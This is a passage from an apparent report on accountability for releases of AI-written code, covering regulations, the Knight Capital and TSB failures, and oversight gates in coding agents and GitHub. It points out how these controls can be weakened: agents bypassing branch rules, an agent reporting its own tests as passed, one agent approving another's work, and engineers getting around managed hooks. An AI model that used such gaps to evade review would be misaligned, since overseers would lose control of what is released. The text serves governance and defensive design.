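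Standard Intelligence recommends a record that is useful whatever the law requires. It contains the decision (approve, reject or defer), the approver's identity, the time, the evidence reviewed and any conditions. More important changes need more senior approvers. A technical expert can approve routine changes, but a substantial modification needs approval from both the head of AI governance and a legal adviser.

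### Card payments and company accounts

The online shop has more immediate obligations because it takes card payments. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) is a private standard that the card companies enforce through contracts. The rule on changes in version 4.0.1, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, covers every component of the live systems. For each change, the shop must document the reason and the security impact, test that the change does not harm security, and have a procedure for returning to a secure state. It also needs "documented change approval by authorized parties".

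Whether software can be an authorized party is debatable. The requirement doesn't mention a person, but the standard's non-binding guidance recommends approval by individuals with the authority and knowledge to understand the change's impact. An assessor would probably expect a person's name on each change, or at least on the rule that lets a class of changes through.

PCI DSS sets stricter requirements for manual code review than for automated review. Companies may use either method or both, according to the copy of the standard on WithPCI. For manual reviews, requirement 6.2.3.1 in that copy adds that the reviewer must be someone other than the author and that management must approve the code before release. Because these conditions don't apply to automated reviews, a company that replaced its human reviewers with an AI model could drop management's approval of the code, though it would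 still need the documented approval of the change.

The PCI Security Standards Council, which publishes the standard, is firmer about audits. Its *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) rules out AI as an assessor and leaves ultimate responsibility with the human assessor. This applies to the people who check the shop's compliance, not to those who approve its releases. The shop must give a chief information security officer or another knowledgeable executive formal responsibility for security, and it must keep its audit logs for at least 12 months.

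If the shop's shares trade on a US exchange, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 applies as well. Section 404 requires management to assess every year whether the company's internal control over financial reporting is effective, and at larger companies an outside auditor also gives an opinion. The law doesn't mention software releases, but software that calculates shipping charges affects the revenue figure, so the auditors need to know that nobody can change it without authorization. They typically take a sample of the year's changes and look for evidence that someone requested, tested and approved each one, and that developers could not release their own code alone. A company can fail for lack of this evidence even if every change was harmless.

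AS 2201, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's auditing standard for this work, lets an auditor rely on last year's test of an automated control, such as a program that matches invoices to orders, if the control has not changed and the company's controls over program changes are effective. A pipeline reuses evidence records in much the same way. A weak release gate can therefore create a good deal of extra audit work for a company. The rule also depends on an automated control behaving the same way until somebody changes it, which is hard to show for an AI reviewer that runs on a supplier's model.

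The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report and accept responsibility for internal controls. An executive who willfully certifies a report, knowing that it doesn't meet the legal requirements, faces up to 20 years in prison. The executives certify the reports and the system of controls, not each software release. The Act sets no retention period for release approvals, but management must keep evidence to support its yearly assessment, and auditors must keep their own papers for seven years.

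### Banks and insurers in the EU

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. Article 9 requires these firms to have a documented process for recording, testing, assessing, approving, implementing and verifying all changes to their computer systems, including software. The appropriate managers must approve this process, including the design of the gate, but DORA doesn't specify who or what approves a release.

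The detailed rules, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, require the functions that approve changes to be independent of the functions that request and implement them. For emergency changes, the firm may complete the assessment and approval after implementation. A "function" need not be an individual, so an automated gate that a separate team controls might qualify. The case for independence is weaker if an AI reviewer is built on the same model as the coding agent, even if different teams run them.

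A firm's management body, usually its board, is ultimately responsible for technology risk, and a firm that buys technology services remains fully responsible for its own compliance. DORA sets no fixed retention period for change approvals. Firms choose how long to keep their logs based on their purpose.

### What a signature must contain

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most exact rules on the form of an approval. Under 21 CFR 11.50, an electronically signed record must show the signer's printed name, the date and time, and the meaning of the signature, such as review, approval, responsibility or authorship. Stating the meaning prevents a company from presenting a reviewer's signature as an approval. Liu's typed approvals have the same purpose.

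Section 11.70 requires each signature to be linked to its record so that nobody can copy it to another record. Section 11.100 requires each signature to belong to one individual and bars anyone else from using it, so neither a coding agent nor a shared account can sign. If an engineer lets an agent sign with her credentials, the signature will breach the rules even though the log will look correct.

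Section 11.50 doesn't require the criteria version or expiry condition that a full gate decision record includes, so a properly signed approval can still be out of date.

The FDA's other regulations, not its signature rules, determine when a company needs an approval. Since February 2026, its regulations for medical devices have incorporated the international quality standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to review, verify and approve design changes before implementing them. A pipeline can run all the tests on a software update for an insulin pump, but if the manufacturer records the approval as an electronic signature, a person has to give it. Under ISO 13485, the manufacturer must keep its records for at least the lifetime of the device, and at least two years after releasing it. It must keep any audit trail for as long as the records the trail covers.

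### What falls on the producer

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, including software customers use over the internet. People can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence if defective software injures them, damages their property or destroys data they don't use professionally.

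A careful approval is therefore no defence if the product was defective. The manufacturer also remains liable if the defect came from a later update under its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The directive has no exception for code that an AI agent wrote. It would not help the shop's customers, though, because it does not cover purely financial losses such as a double shipping charge.

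Records matter in such a case because a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The directive doesn't require companies to keep release records, but claims are possible for ten years after a product reaches the market, and for 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. A company that deletes its approval records after six months may therefore not have them when it needs to defend itself against a claim.

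The Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. From 11 December 2027, they must also assess a product's security risks, release it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and handle new ones for a support period of normally at least five years.

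The manufacturer must issue a signed declaration that the product meets the requirements. The declaration must include the signer's name and position, and the manufacturer must keep it with the technical documentation for at least ten years. The declaration applies to the product, so an ordinary security update doesn't usually need a new one.

### Knight Capital

Two enforcement cases from before coding agents show what regulators object to after a bad release. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, was installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to the exchanges. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician missed one server. No second technician reviewed the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that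 required a review.

The eighth server still contained Power Peg, a routine that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares already bought or sold and stopped when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counting function elsewhere and didn't retest the routine. The new code reused the setting that had switched Power Peg on. On 1 August, incoming orders therefore started the old routine on the eighth server, and it didn't stop when customers' orders were complete.

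Within about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders had produced 4 million trades. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which started Power Peg there too. Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

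The SEC faulted Knight rather than the technician, finding that the firm had violated the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to limit the risks of their connection to the exchanges. Knight had no adequate check on orders leaving the faulty system and no automatic stop linked to the firm's overall capital limits. It also lacked adequate procedures for deploying code and responding to incidents, and its written description of its controls was incomplete.

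The SEC thought that "a simple double-check" under a written procedure could have prevented the disaster. A program could have done the check. By comparing digests of the code on all eight servers, it would have found the one that differed, probably more reliably than a tired second technician.

The rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply. The SEC held that this did not meet the requirement and counted it as a violation by the firm, though it accepted that the wording was an unintentional drafting error. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar error. NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC* records that Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

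### TSB

In the TSB case, the regulator also penalized an individual. Under the UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, banks assign specific responsibilities to named senior managers, who must take reasonable steps to make sure their part of the business follows the rules.

In April 2018, TSB, a UK bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform over a weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed and all 550 branches had problems. Returning to the old platform was practically impossible once the move was complete, and the bank took until December to resolve everything.

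The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) describes a heavily documented gate at TSB. There was a grid of assurance questions, a virtual data room of evidence, written attestations from the heads of business functions, and opinions from the risk and audit teams. The memorandum recommending going ahead ran to 972 pages. The attestations were identical, except that the chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, included an extra paragraph about the main supplier, SABIS, which belonged to the same group as TSB. He reported that SABIS had confirmed it would be ready, and added, "I am satisfied that this confirmation can be relied upon."

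The confirmation was a letter dated 5 April, when some tests were still incomplete. It relied partly on assurances from SABIS's own suppliers, most of which came with caveats about unfinished work. Abarca did not ask for an updated letter before the board met on 18 April, and the board papers did not include the original.

The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the soundness of UK banks, fined Abarca for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised SABIS properly, not simply because the release failed. It found that he had relied too heavily on the letter without investigating or challenging it. He had also not ensured that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had moved to the platform earlier. It did not find that he had been dishonest or reckless. It set the fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income, and reduced it to £81,620 because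 he settled early.

Mishcon de Reya's *First SMCR fine imposed for failed IT migration in 2018* (2023) puts TSB's own fines far higher, at £48.65 million, of which £18.9 million went to the Prudential Regulation Authority and the rest to the Financial Conduct Authority.

An automated gate could have rejected the letter because of its age or because tests were unfinished. Abarca should have asked whether SABIS had examined its suppliers' assurances critically, which the gate could not have judged. The same reasoning would probably apply to an executive who relayed an AI reviewer's verdict without asking what the reviewer had tested.

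### What an automated gate can satisfy

| Rules | Must a person approve each release? | Who answers for the process? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No, unless the provider's instructions require it | Provider and deployer |
| PCI DSS | Debatable; management must approve code reviewed by hand | Executive responsible for security |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Not under the statute, but auditors look for approvals | Chief executive and chief financial officer |
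| DORA | Each change needs approval, but not expressly a person's | Management body |
| FDA device and signature rules | In practice yes, for design changes | Manufacturer; signers answer for their signatures |
| Product Liability Directive | No | Manufacturer |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No | Manufacturer |
| US market access rule | No | The broker, with a yearly certificate from its chief executive |

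Software can meet the requirements to test a change, compare versions, keep logs and hold back a release that lacks evidence. It can often do this better than people. At Knight, for example, people missed a server that an automated version check could have caught. Software can also enforce separation of duties if the people or agents who write the changes cannot alter the gate. However, a development platform may delete its logs long before a ten-year liability period ends.

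Other duties need a person. Software cannot provide an FDA signature, certify accounts or a broker's controls, or serve as the competent overseer under Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act. It also cannot take the reasonable steps required of a senior manager, although it can supply evidence of those steps. Most of these duties arise before or after release, when someone has to approve the rules, question the evidence and check that the controls still work.

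PCI DSS and DORA both require approval without clearly requiring a human approver. A cautious company could have a named manager approve a version of the gate's criteria for a defined class of low-risk changes. The automated gate would then apply those criteria, and the company would store both the manager's approval and the gate's result with each release. This fits DORA's requirement that managers approve the process. Under PCI DSS, the company should ask its assessor first, since the assessor may still want a person to approve each change.

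## What coding tools and platforms enforce and record

A company can store a manager's approval and a gate's result with each release only if its tools produce and keep both. Most teams use the gates that come with their coding agent and with a code-hosting platform such as GitHub rather than build their own, and they accept each product's terms of service. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares what these products stop and record, according to their documentation, with what the terms require of users.

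Farrag and Saber archived 121 items, 107 of them distinct documents, and date their findings to 16 August 2026. The items cover four coding agents (GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, Cursor, Devin and Anthropic's Claude Code), the GitHub controls that apply to agents' work, and 18 policy documents from seven providers. They followed a change through nine events: task assignment, plan approval, writing the change, opening the pull request, running the checks, review, approval, merge and deployment. They examined five dimensions: who may act, who acted and under which identity, who must check the work, who bears the consequences under the terms, and what record remains.

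Farrag classified the mechanisms first. A second coder then repeated 25 of the decisions without seeing his labels, and they agreed on 23. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that discounts chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.81 for whether a mechanism enforces a check and 0.75 for who performs it. Both figures are imprecise because the samples were small. Both disagreements concerned the same mechanism, for which the second coder could not find a quoted sentence in the archive because the page had failed to download.

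Other readers also refuted five of the study's eight original claims that a vendor documented nothing on some point. Farrag and Saber corrected these, but some of the absences they still report may also be wrong. The study also covers only documentation, so it could miss a gate that a tool enforces but its vendor never describes, or a team that fully reviews changes its settings would let through unread.

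### Who checks, and whether the tool waits

Farrag and Saber assess human oversight in coding tools by asking separately whether the tool blocks progress until a check happens and whether a person performs that check. They started with a single scale from a person in control to no person at all, as governance frameworks usually do, but a Cursor product that approves pull requests did not fit on it.

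| | A person performs the check | Software performs the check |
|---|---|---|
| The tool waits | Required approvals; Copilot's bar on approving or merging its own pull request; Claude Code's auto-mode blocks | Required test results; Cursor's approving agent |
| The tool doesn't wait | Advice to review before merging | AI reviewers that only comment, such as Cursor's Bugbot |

Required approvals are the most familiar control that platforms enforce. Copilot's cloud agent also cannot approve or merge a pull request that it wrote. Approval from the person who gave it the task doesn't count toward the required number either, which restores some of the separation of duties that agents tend to erode. However, the bar on merging is weaker than it looks, because GitHub also offers "agent merge", in which a Copilot session fixes whatever is blocking a pull request and merges it as soon as the platform's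 rules allow.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. By default, it blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, approving its own pull request, switching off automated tests or deploying to production. A person can then retry the blocked action with a manual approval. Farrag and Saber classify this control under "person" because only a person can lift the block. This classification is debatable because a model decides what to block, and if it fails to recognize a production deployment, nobody is asked to approve it. Outside auto mode, the documentation only advises users to review changes before merging.

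Cursor's agent rates the risk of each pull request and can approve those at or below a preset threshold. Automated tests have blocked merges for years, and simple bots have long approved routine library updates under fixed rules without assessing the code. Farrag and Saber argue that Cursor's agent is new because it combines judging the content of a particular change with issuing an approval that the documented record doesn't distinguish from a person's.

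Even a tool that waits for a person can enforce only an action. By default, GitHub won't run automated workflows on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises reading the code first, but the click starts the workflows whether or not the person has read it.

### Gates with an off switch

Of the 18 mechanisms in the study's main table, 15 make the tool wait for a check. The vendors describe 13 of those 15 as mechanisms that a team turns on, can turn off, or can let some people bypass. The two exceptions are Copilot's bar on its own pull requests and a prompt that Devin shows before it deploys through its own hosting feature. That feature is off for enterprise organizations, so the prompt won't appear for many large customers.

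The total of 15 depends on a coding rule that Farrag and Saber wrote down only after coding. The rule counts a gate as enforced even if it exists only in a mode that users can choose not to enter. Without the rule, the total is 11.

The documentation also doesn't always state whether a gate is on by default. For nine of the 15, Farrag and Saber had to infer that it starts switched off, usually from instructions for turning it on. A team reading the documentation therefore can't always tell what protection it has before it configures anything.

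Some of the vendors' advice weakens the gates further. If a rule about who may write commits blocks Copilot, GitHub suggests adding the agent to the accounts that can bypass the rule. Cursor's merge queue, which merges approved changes in order, needs permission to bypass the repository's merge restrictions.

### Setting up a gate on GitHub

Suppose the online shop keeps its code on GitHub and wants one gate before the merge and another before deployment to the live shop.

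An administrator protects the main branch and sets how many people with write access must approve a merge. The organization can also require particular reviewers for particular files. In the examples from GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026), changes to login code need two reviews from the security team, and database changes need one from the data team.

By default, GitHub keeps an approval in place when the code changes. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can choose to dismiss stale approvals. GitHub then records the edits the reviewer approved and cancels the approval if those edits change, whether through a new commit or because a related pull request has merged. This is close to the exact-version condition of Pang and colleagues, although GitHub compares the edits and not only the commit identifier.

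The alternative to dismissing earlier approvals is to require that someone other than the last person to push code approves the latest version. Earlier approvals then remain valid, which saves time on long reviews. GitHub considers dismissal safer if a team worries that someone might slip new content into an approved pull request. The alternative is also weak with agents because it compares accounts. If an agent pushes code through its own account, the engineer who directed it counts as a different person and may be able to approve the work alone. GitHub prevents this for Copilot's cloud agent, but the general setting doesn't.

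GitHub treats a required test result, which it calls a status check, as passed if its status is successful, skipped or neutral, so a merge can go through even if a security scan was skipped. By contrast, the consulting firm's AGO gate never counts missing evidence as a pass. Unless the administrator names the app that must report a check, any person or program with write access can set its status. An agent with that access could therefore report that its own tests had passed.

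To set up the deployment gate, the administrator defines an "environment", such as the live shop, and lists up to six people or teams as reviewers. Only one of them needs to approve, according to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, so a longer list makes the gate easier to pass. The reviewers need only read access to the repository.

Until October 2023, a listed reviewer on GitHub could both start a deployment and approve it. GitHub's *Actions* (2023) announced an option that prevents this, but an administrator has to turn it on. By default, administrators can also skip the gate, an ability GitHub (2023) introduced in March of that year as "break glass" (emergency access).

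The reviewer opens the waiting deployment, selects the environment, and presses "Approve and deploy" or "Reject". A comment is optional. An administrator who bypasses the gate gets a form with a space for the reason, so the record of a bypass may explain more than the record of a normal approval. GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* also notes that private repositories can have required reviewers only on the Enterprise plan, so teams with private code on a cheaper plan can't use this gate.

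| Setting | Default or looser option | Stricter option |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after the edits change | Stays valid | Dismiss it |
| Source of a check result | Any account with write access | A named app |
| Administrators at the merge gate | Exempt | Apply the rules to them |
| Approving one's own deployment | Allowed | Prevent it |
| Administrators at the deployment gate | Can bypass it | Disallow bypassing |

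Even with every stricter branch setting on, the approval has no time limit and no record of which version of the shop's review rules the approver applied. A full gate decision record includes both, so the shop would have to keep them elsewhere.

### When an agent gives the approval

Cursor's approving agent considers a risk score, the findings of Cursor's other AI reviewers, the team's own criteria and any policy files in the repository. Cursor's *PR Routing & Approval* states that it does not replace a full code review. (Cursor has been called Grok Build since 30 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports.)

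The agent waits about eight minutes for the other AI reviewers and withholds approval if one is still running. If a reviewer skipped the latest commit or never started on it, the agent decides without that reviewer's findings, so it may approve a commit that has had no security review.

By default, the agent reports a successful check whenever it finishes, even if it declined to approve. If a team requires this check before merging but keeps the default, the check does not block a merge when the agent declines to approve. On Cursor's Team plans, every member can also edit the agent's configuration, including the engineers whose changes it reviews, while on Enterprise plans only administrators can edit it.

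GitHub announced the same arrangement on 1 September 2026, 16 days after the date of Farrag and Saber's findings. Administrators can let Copilot's reviewer give approvals that count toward the required number (*Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The feature is in public preview and off by default. Administrators can limit it to certain files, and a new commit cancels the approval.

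A few days earlier, GitHub (2026) had extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests written by bots, including Copilot's own cloud agent. The September announcement doesn't exclude those pull requests from approval, so one Copilot product might approve what another wrote. That would be hard to reconcile with GitHub's earlier assurance that a human must review and merge the agent's work.

Cursor and Copilot take their review rules from different branches. If a pull request changes one of Cursor's approval policies, the agent applies the old version from the main branch, or calls for human review if it can't determine that version. A pull request therefore can't loosen the policy used to review it. Copilot reads its review instructions from the branch under review, so that teams can test new instructions before merging them. This does little harm when Copilot only comments. Once its approval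 counts, whoever writes the change can also rewrite part of the criteria for approving it, and Copilot applies whichever version of the criteria that branch contains.

Copilot also doesn't review some file types, including the lists that determine which outside libraries a program uses. An administrator who lets Copilot approve changes should probably exclude those files. GitHub advises customers to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

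Other vendors sell agents that can approve pull requests. Greptile lets its agent approve a change only if the change is below a risk cap and has a perfect review score. cubic lets customers decide how serious an unresolved problem must be to block approval. At the most lenient setting, its agent can post findings on a pull request and then approve it.

AI models are also deciding which requests reach a person. When Copilot asks permission to run a command or open a web address, a model can let clearly safe requests proceed and send the rest to the user. GitHub (2026) made this option generally available in October. It reduces interruptions, but the user has no chance to stop a dangerous request that the model mistakes for a safe one.

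### A release hook that checks the ticket

Companies can also write gates of their own. Anthropic publishes an example for Claude Code that uses a hook, a script that runs before the agent acts and can allow the action, ask a person or block it. The example concerns an insurer's customer portal with three environments:

- For the development system, the hook allows every release.
- For staging, it asks the person running the session to confirm. If the pipeline is releasing from the main line, it treats the approved merge as the approval.
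- For production, the agent has to supply a version and the number of a change ticket. The script looks up the ticket and allows the release only if a release manager has approved it for exactly that version. Otherwise it blocks the release and tells the agent how to obtain approval.

If the script can't start or takes too long, Claude Code blocks the release.

The script checks the approval and the exact version, but not the other conditions in Pang and colleagues' receipt. It doesn't check whether an earlier release has already used the ticket or how old the approval is, and it relies on the ticket system to establish who may approve. If the online shop used this hook and rolled back Monday's release, the same ticket would authorize the faulty version again unless the ticket system had closed it.

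Anthropic lists three limits. An engineer can make a session look like a pipeline release from the main line, although this skips only a prompt that the same engineer would have answered. The script identifies each environment by a server name, which anyone adding a server can choose, so a production server could be labelled as development. An engineer can also change the script's answer by altering the session's settings, even for a production release.

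Anthropic's remedy for mislabelled servers is to have the production server check the ticket too. Bindschaedler and colleagues' design similarly places the check with the program that holds the login. The agent must also be unable to edit the tickets.

Engineers can switch off the hook if it is in a project's own settings, but not if it is in "managed" settings, which the company controls. If the managed settings come from Anthropic's online console, however, an engineer can get around them on a device that the company doesn't manage, and they don't apply when Claude Code runs through some other cloud providers. The hook is therefore better protection against an agent's mistakes than against a determined engineer.

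GitHub recently applied the exact-version idea to batches of packages on npm, its library of JavaScript packages. One approval can now release several packages together. The approval covers only the packages and versions shown to the approver at the time, according to the 30 November announcement reprinted in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes*. Releasing packages together prevents half-finished releases, but a person who approves 40 packages with one confirmation probably looks less closely at each.

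### How long the records last

Farrag and Saber found no stated limit on how long commits, pull requests or merges are kept. GitHub's audit log, the central list of who did what in an organization, keeps review events for 180 days and records of direct code transfers for seven days.

The log entry also has a field for whether the actor was an AI agent, but none for whether the reviewer approved the change or only commented, or for what the reviewer assessed. Cursor's agent can use the account of the person who set it up, and Farrag and Saber found nothing to indicate that GitHub would mark an approval made this way as an agent's.

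They conclude that seven months after a merge, the published record cannot show who endorsed a change or on what basis. The claim about who endorsed it seems too strong. GitHub's instructions for Copilot distinguish an "Approve" review from a "Comment" review, and the pull request shows which kind each reviewer left. An investigator could usually find the approver's name there, provided that the company still had the repository. The claim about the basis holds, because neither the published record nor the pull request shows what the approver examined.

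Farrag and Saber considered all 36 combinations of the four tools and nine events and found no documented record showing that anyone did the checking the terms require. The records show only actions, so an engineer can approve a change unread and still leave a complete entry. If an engineer studies a change for an hour and merges it without submitting a review, that hour goes unrecorded.

Tools also record authorship differently. Copilot's commits name the agent as author and the person as co-author. Claude Code can reply to review comments through the user's own account, with only a label in the text to show that an AI wrote the reply. Users can turn off the line that credits Claude Code in commits. An auditor who wants to separate people's work from agents' work needs a different method for each tool.

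Vendors have started to close some of these gaps. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) announced in November that other programs can now identify Copilot's output automatically, which should help companies that export their records. Claude Code can export a timestamped record of each permission decision, including whether a hook made it. But versions from before mid-November 2026 leave no record when a managed hook refuses some kinds of request, so an auditor might find no evidence that the gate ever stopped anything.

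### What the providers' terms ask of users

The contracts are much clearer about who is responsible. GitHub's terms for individual users make them responsible for reviewing, testing and validating the AI's output before they use it. Under Cursor's terms, users are responsible for evaluating its suggestions and bear the risks. For a feature that runs code without human review, the terms also require users to have safeguards, testing and monitoring in place. Anthropic, JetBrains and Sourcegraph also make customers responsible for checking the output.

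GitHub's contracts for large business customers are an exception. Farrag and Saber searched three of them for 21 terms associated with checking and found no express duty to verify output. Those customers probably run the most agents, so the omission is odd. It doesn't free them from responsibility, because general law may still impose a duty, and the contracts refer to Microsoft documents that the study didn't include.

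None of the 18 policy documents connects the duty to a point in the pipeline. Farrag and Saber searched them for the names of the nine events and found none used in the software sense. "Assignment", for instance, refers to transferring a contract or a licence. A customer therefore can't tell from the terms whether an approval at the merge gate fulfils the duty or someone must check again before deployment.

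Cursor's terms make the user responsible for evaluating the code, but its approving agent evaluates the code and records an approval. This can be legally consistent, because people often delegate a task and remain responsible for the result. However, the approval looks the same whether a person or the agent made the judgement, so it doesn't show whether the user evaluated the code.

The terms also divide responsibility only between the provider and its customer, usually a company. They don't settle whether the engineer who requested the change, the colleague who approved it or the manager who set the risk threshold must explain a failure. Unless the company names an owner for each gate, its employees will argue about this after a failure.

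### What signing systems prove

Three widely used systems make release records hard to forge. With in-toto, a project lists the steps in its pipeline and who may perform each one, and every step produces a signed statement with digests of its inputs and outputs. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets graded requirements for evidence of how software was produced. Sigstore lets people and programs sign with short-lived keys linked to an existing login and records the signatures in a public log.

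According to Farrag and Saber, these systems establish that a step ran and that a named identity ran it. For the shipping fix, the shop could prove that the package on its servers came from the approved commit and passed through its own build system. If it signed its approvals the same way, it could also prove that the release lead's account had issued one. This proof helps guard against an attacker who swaps the package or an engineer who invents a test result.

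An approval record doesn't show whether the release lead understood the change. The identity it records can also be vague. Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit with a protected key, and GitHub gives those commits a "verified" badge, but the badge confirms only that a commit came from Cursor, not whether a person or the agent wrote it.

Farrag and Saber want platforms to record approvals and comments as different events, and to explain how they identify agents. They acknowledge that reading code leaves no natural trace, and that if companies demanded one, they might get proof of compliance rather than judgement. A company could still require each approver to write a sentence on what they checked and what worried them. Approvers could fake the sentence or have an AI write it, but after a failure an investigator would have something specific to question them about.

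## Tests of automated gates

An automated gate is easier to test than a human approver because researchers can give it thousands of cases with known answers. Some tests check whether a gate applies its rules correctly. Others check whether the software it passes is any good, and the results of those tests are much worse.

### Nine kinds of faulty evidence

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built a working version of their gate, which accepts a stored check result only if it meets their six conditions for valid evidence. They compared it with two simpler designs. A "planner-trusting" gate allows a release whenever all scheduled checks pass. A "signature-only" gate requires a signed pass for every mandatory check and a release built under the current policy, but it does not check who signed each result or which version the result describes.

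Each scenario began with a release that had complete, valid evidence. Mukhopadhyay and Nalla then introduced one fault.

| Fault | Planner-trusting | Signature-only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner skips a fairness check after the data changes | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence comes from another deployment | Released | Released | Held |
| Someone edits a failed privacy result into a pass | Released | Held | Held |
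| The development team signs its own result | Released | Released | Held |
| The evidence is too old | Held | Released | Held |
| The policy changes before the release | Released | Held | Held |
| The team declares a lower risk level | Released | Released | Held |
| A mandatory check never ran | Released | Held | Held |
| A check depends on an input that nobody declared | Released | Released | Released |
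| **Faults held** | **1 of 9** | **3 of 9** | **8 of 9** |

The planner-trusting gate held the candidate with old evidence only because the planner noticed the evidence was old and reran the check, which then failed. All three gates correctly released two sound candidates and held one whose check had failed.

The test mainly confirms that the full gate's code follows its design, because Mukhopadhyay and Nalla chose the faults, and most of them break a condition that they had written into the gate. Stopping eight of the nine faults therefore doesn't mean that the gate would stop 89% of real misuse. The test is more informative about the two simpler gates, which resemble what many companies use. The full gate usually took less than half a millisecond to verify nine checks, so speed isn't a reason to prefer the simpler gates.

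### The replay of 714 pipelines

No gate caught the undeclared input, so Mukhopadhyay and Nalla measured how often this fault occurs. They replayed 38,083 commits from 714 public pipelines that use Data Version Control (DVC), which reruns a stage only if one of its declared inputs has changed. For each commit, their software identified the results DVC would reuse, then searched each stage's code for undeclared project files that the stage imports or mentions. If one of those files had changed, the reused result was stale.

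DVC's rule avoided 83.4% of stage runs, but it reused at least one stale result in 3.3% of commits. These commits occurred in 218 of the pipelines (31%). In their latest versions, 66% of the pipelines had a stage that did not declare all of its own code. This omission can cause a stale result only when an undeclared file changes and no declared file does.

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla compared five rules for deciding what to rerun:

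| Rule | Stage runs needed | Commits with stale results | The same, counting changes to the software environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun everything | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Use declared inputs | 16.6% | 3.3% | 13.2% |
| Add imported code | 18.4% | 0.4% | 10.5% |
| Add imported code and the environment | 26.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Rerun everything after any undeclared change | 54.7% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Software can find imported code automatically, and adding that code to the declarations removed most of the stale results with little overhead. The last column is less reassuring, because an update to an outside library can change a result even if the project's own code stays the same, and no one can tell from the code how often that matters. A cautious team would probably choose the fourth rule, which still avoids almost three-quarters of the runs.

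Mukhopadhyay and Nalla checked 40 of the software's findings by hand, chosen at random. In 36 of them the stage did depend on an undeclared file, and in the other four the software was wrong. In 14 of the 36, the change had plausibly altered the result, for example by rewriting the instructions given to an AI model under test. The other 22 changes were harmless, such as a new constant that nothing used. If these proportions hold generally, about 1.2% of commits reused a result that a fresh run would have changed.

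They also tried to confirm this by running the old code for a sample of 40 cases. Only three gave a usable comparison, and the output changed in one of them. Most of the others failed because of missing files, missing packages or errors in the code. The 1.2% estimate therefore comes mostly from reading code.

Stale results were most common in model evaluation stages, where they made up 4.9% of reused results, compared with 2.8% in training and 2.0% in data preparation. This is a problem for gates because they rely on evaluation results as evidence.

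The 714 pipelines include many student and personal projects, and a commit is not a release. Companies may declare their inputs more carefully, or less. The software also missed files that a program finds only while running, so the true rate in these projects may be higher than 3.3%.

### The Cook County assessor

The Cook County Assessor's Office in Illinois publishes the code for the pipeline that produces its initial valuations of homes. One stage calculates statistics on whether those valuations are uniform and whether the office treats cheap and expensive homes alike.

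In January 2024, a developer corrected one line of that stage's script, which was supposed to keep estimated values from falling below 1 but had capped them at 1 instead. The pipeline's declarations listed data and settings but not scripts, so DVC would have kept the old statistics after the correction, and a gate that compared only declared inputs would have accepted them.

The replay found stale results in 83 of the 264 commits before August 2024, and 50 of those involved the evaluation stage. That month the maintainers added the scripts to the declarations, as the analysis recommends, and the replay found no stale results in the next 141 commits. This is good support for the method. The replay does not show that the county relied on outdated statistics, since someone may have rerun the stage by hand.

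### Why spot checks catch so little

Rerunning a random 10% of reused checks looks like a good defence in theory. By Mukhopadhyay and Nalla's detection formula, a fault that matters in 20 releases would then have a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of going undetected.

In the replay, spot checks at the same 10% rate exposed a stale result in only 46% of the affected pipelines. The formula gives about 46% for a fault that matters six times rather than 20, and many real faults probably matter even less often. The formula also assumes that every rerun of a stale check reveals the problem. If only 35% of reruns produce a different result, as the hand examination suggests, the chance of detection per release drops from 10% to 3.5%, and the chance that the fault survives 20 releases is 0.965²⁰, or about 49%.

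Fixing one undeclared input also does little to prevent the next. When the simulated team declared each missing input as they found it, stale reuse fell by only 22%, because new files kept bringing new undeclared inputs. It fell by 55% when the team began adding all imported code automatically after the first discovery, and by 87% when they added imported code from the start. A team that finds a mismatch should therefore repair that declaration and distrust the pipeline's other declarations too.

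### AI reviewers with clear rules

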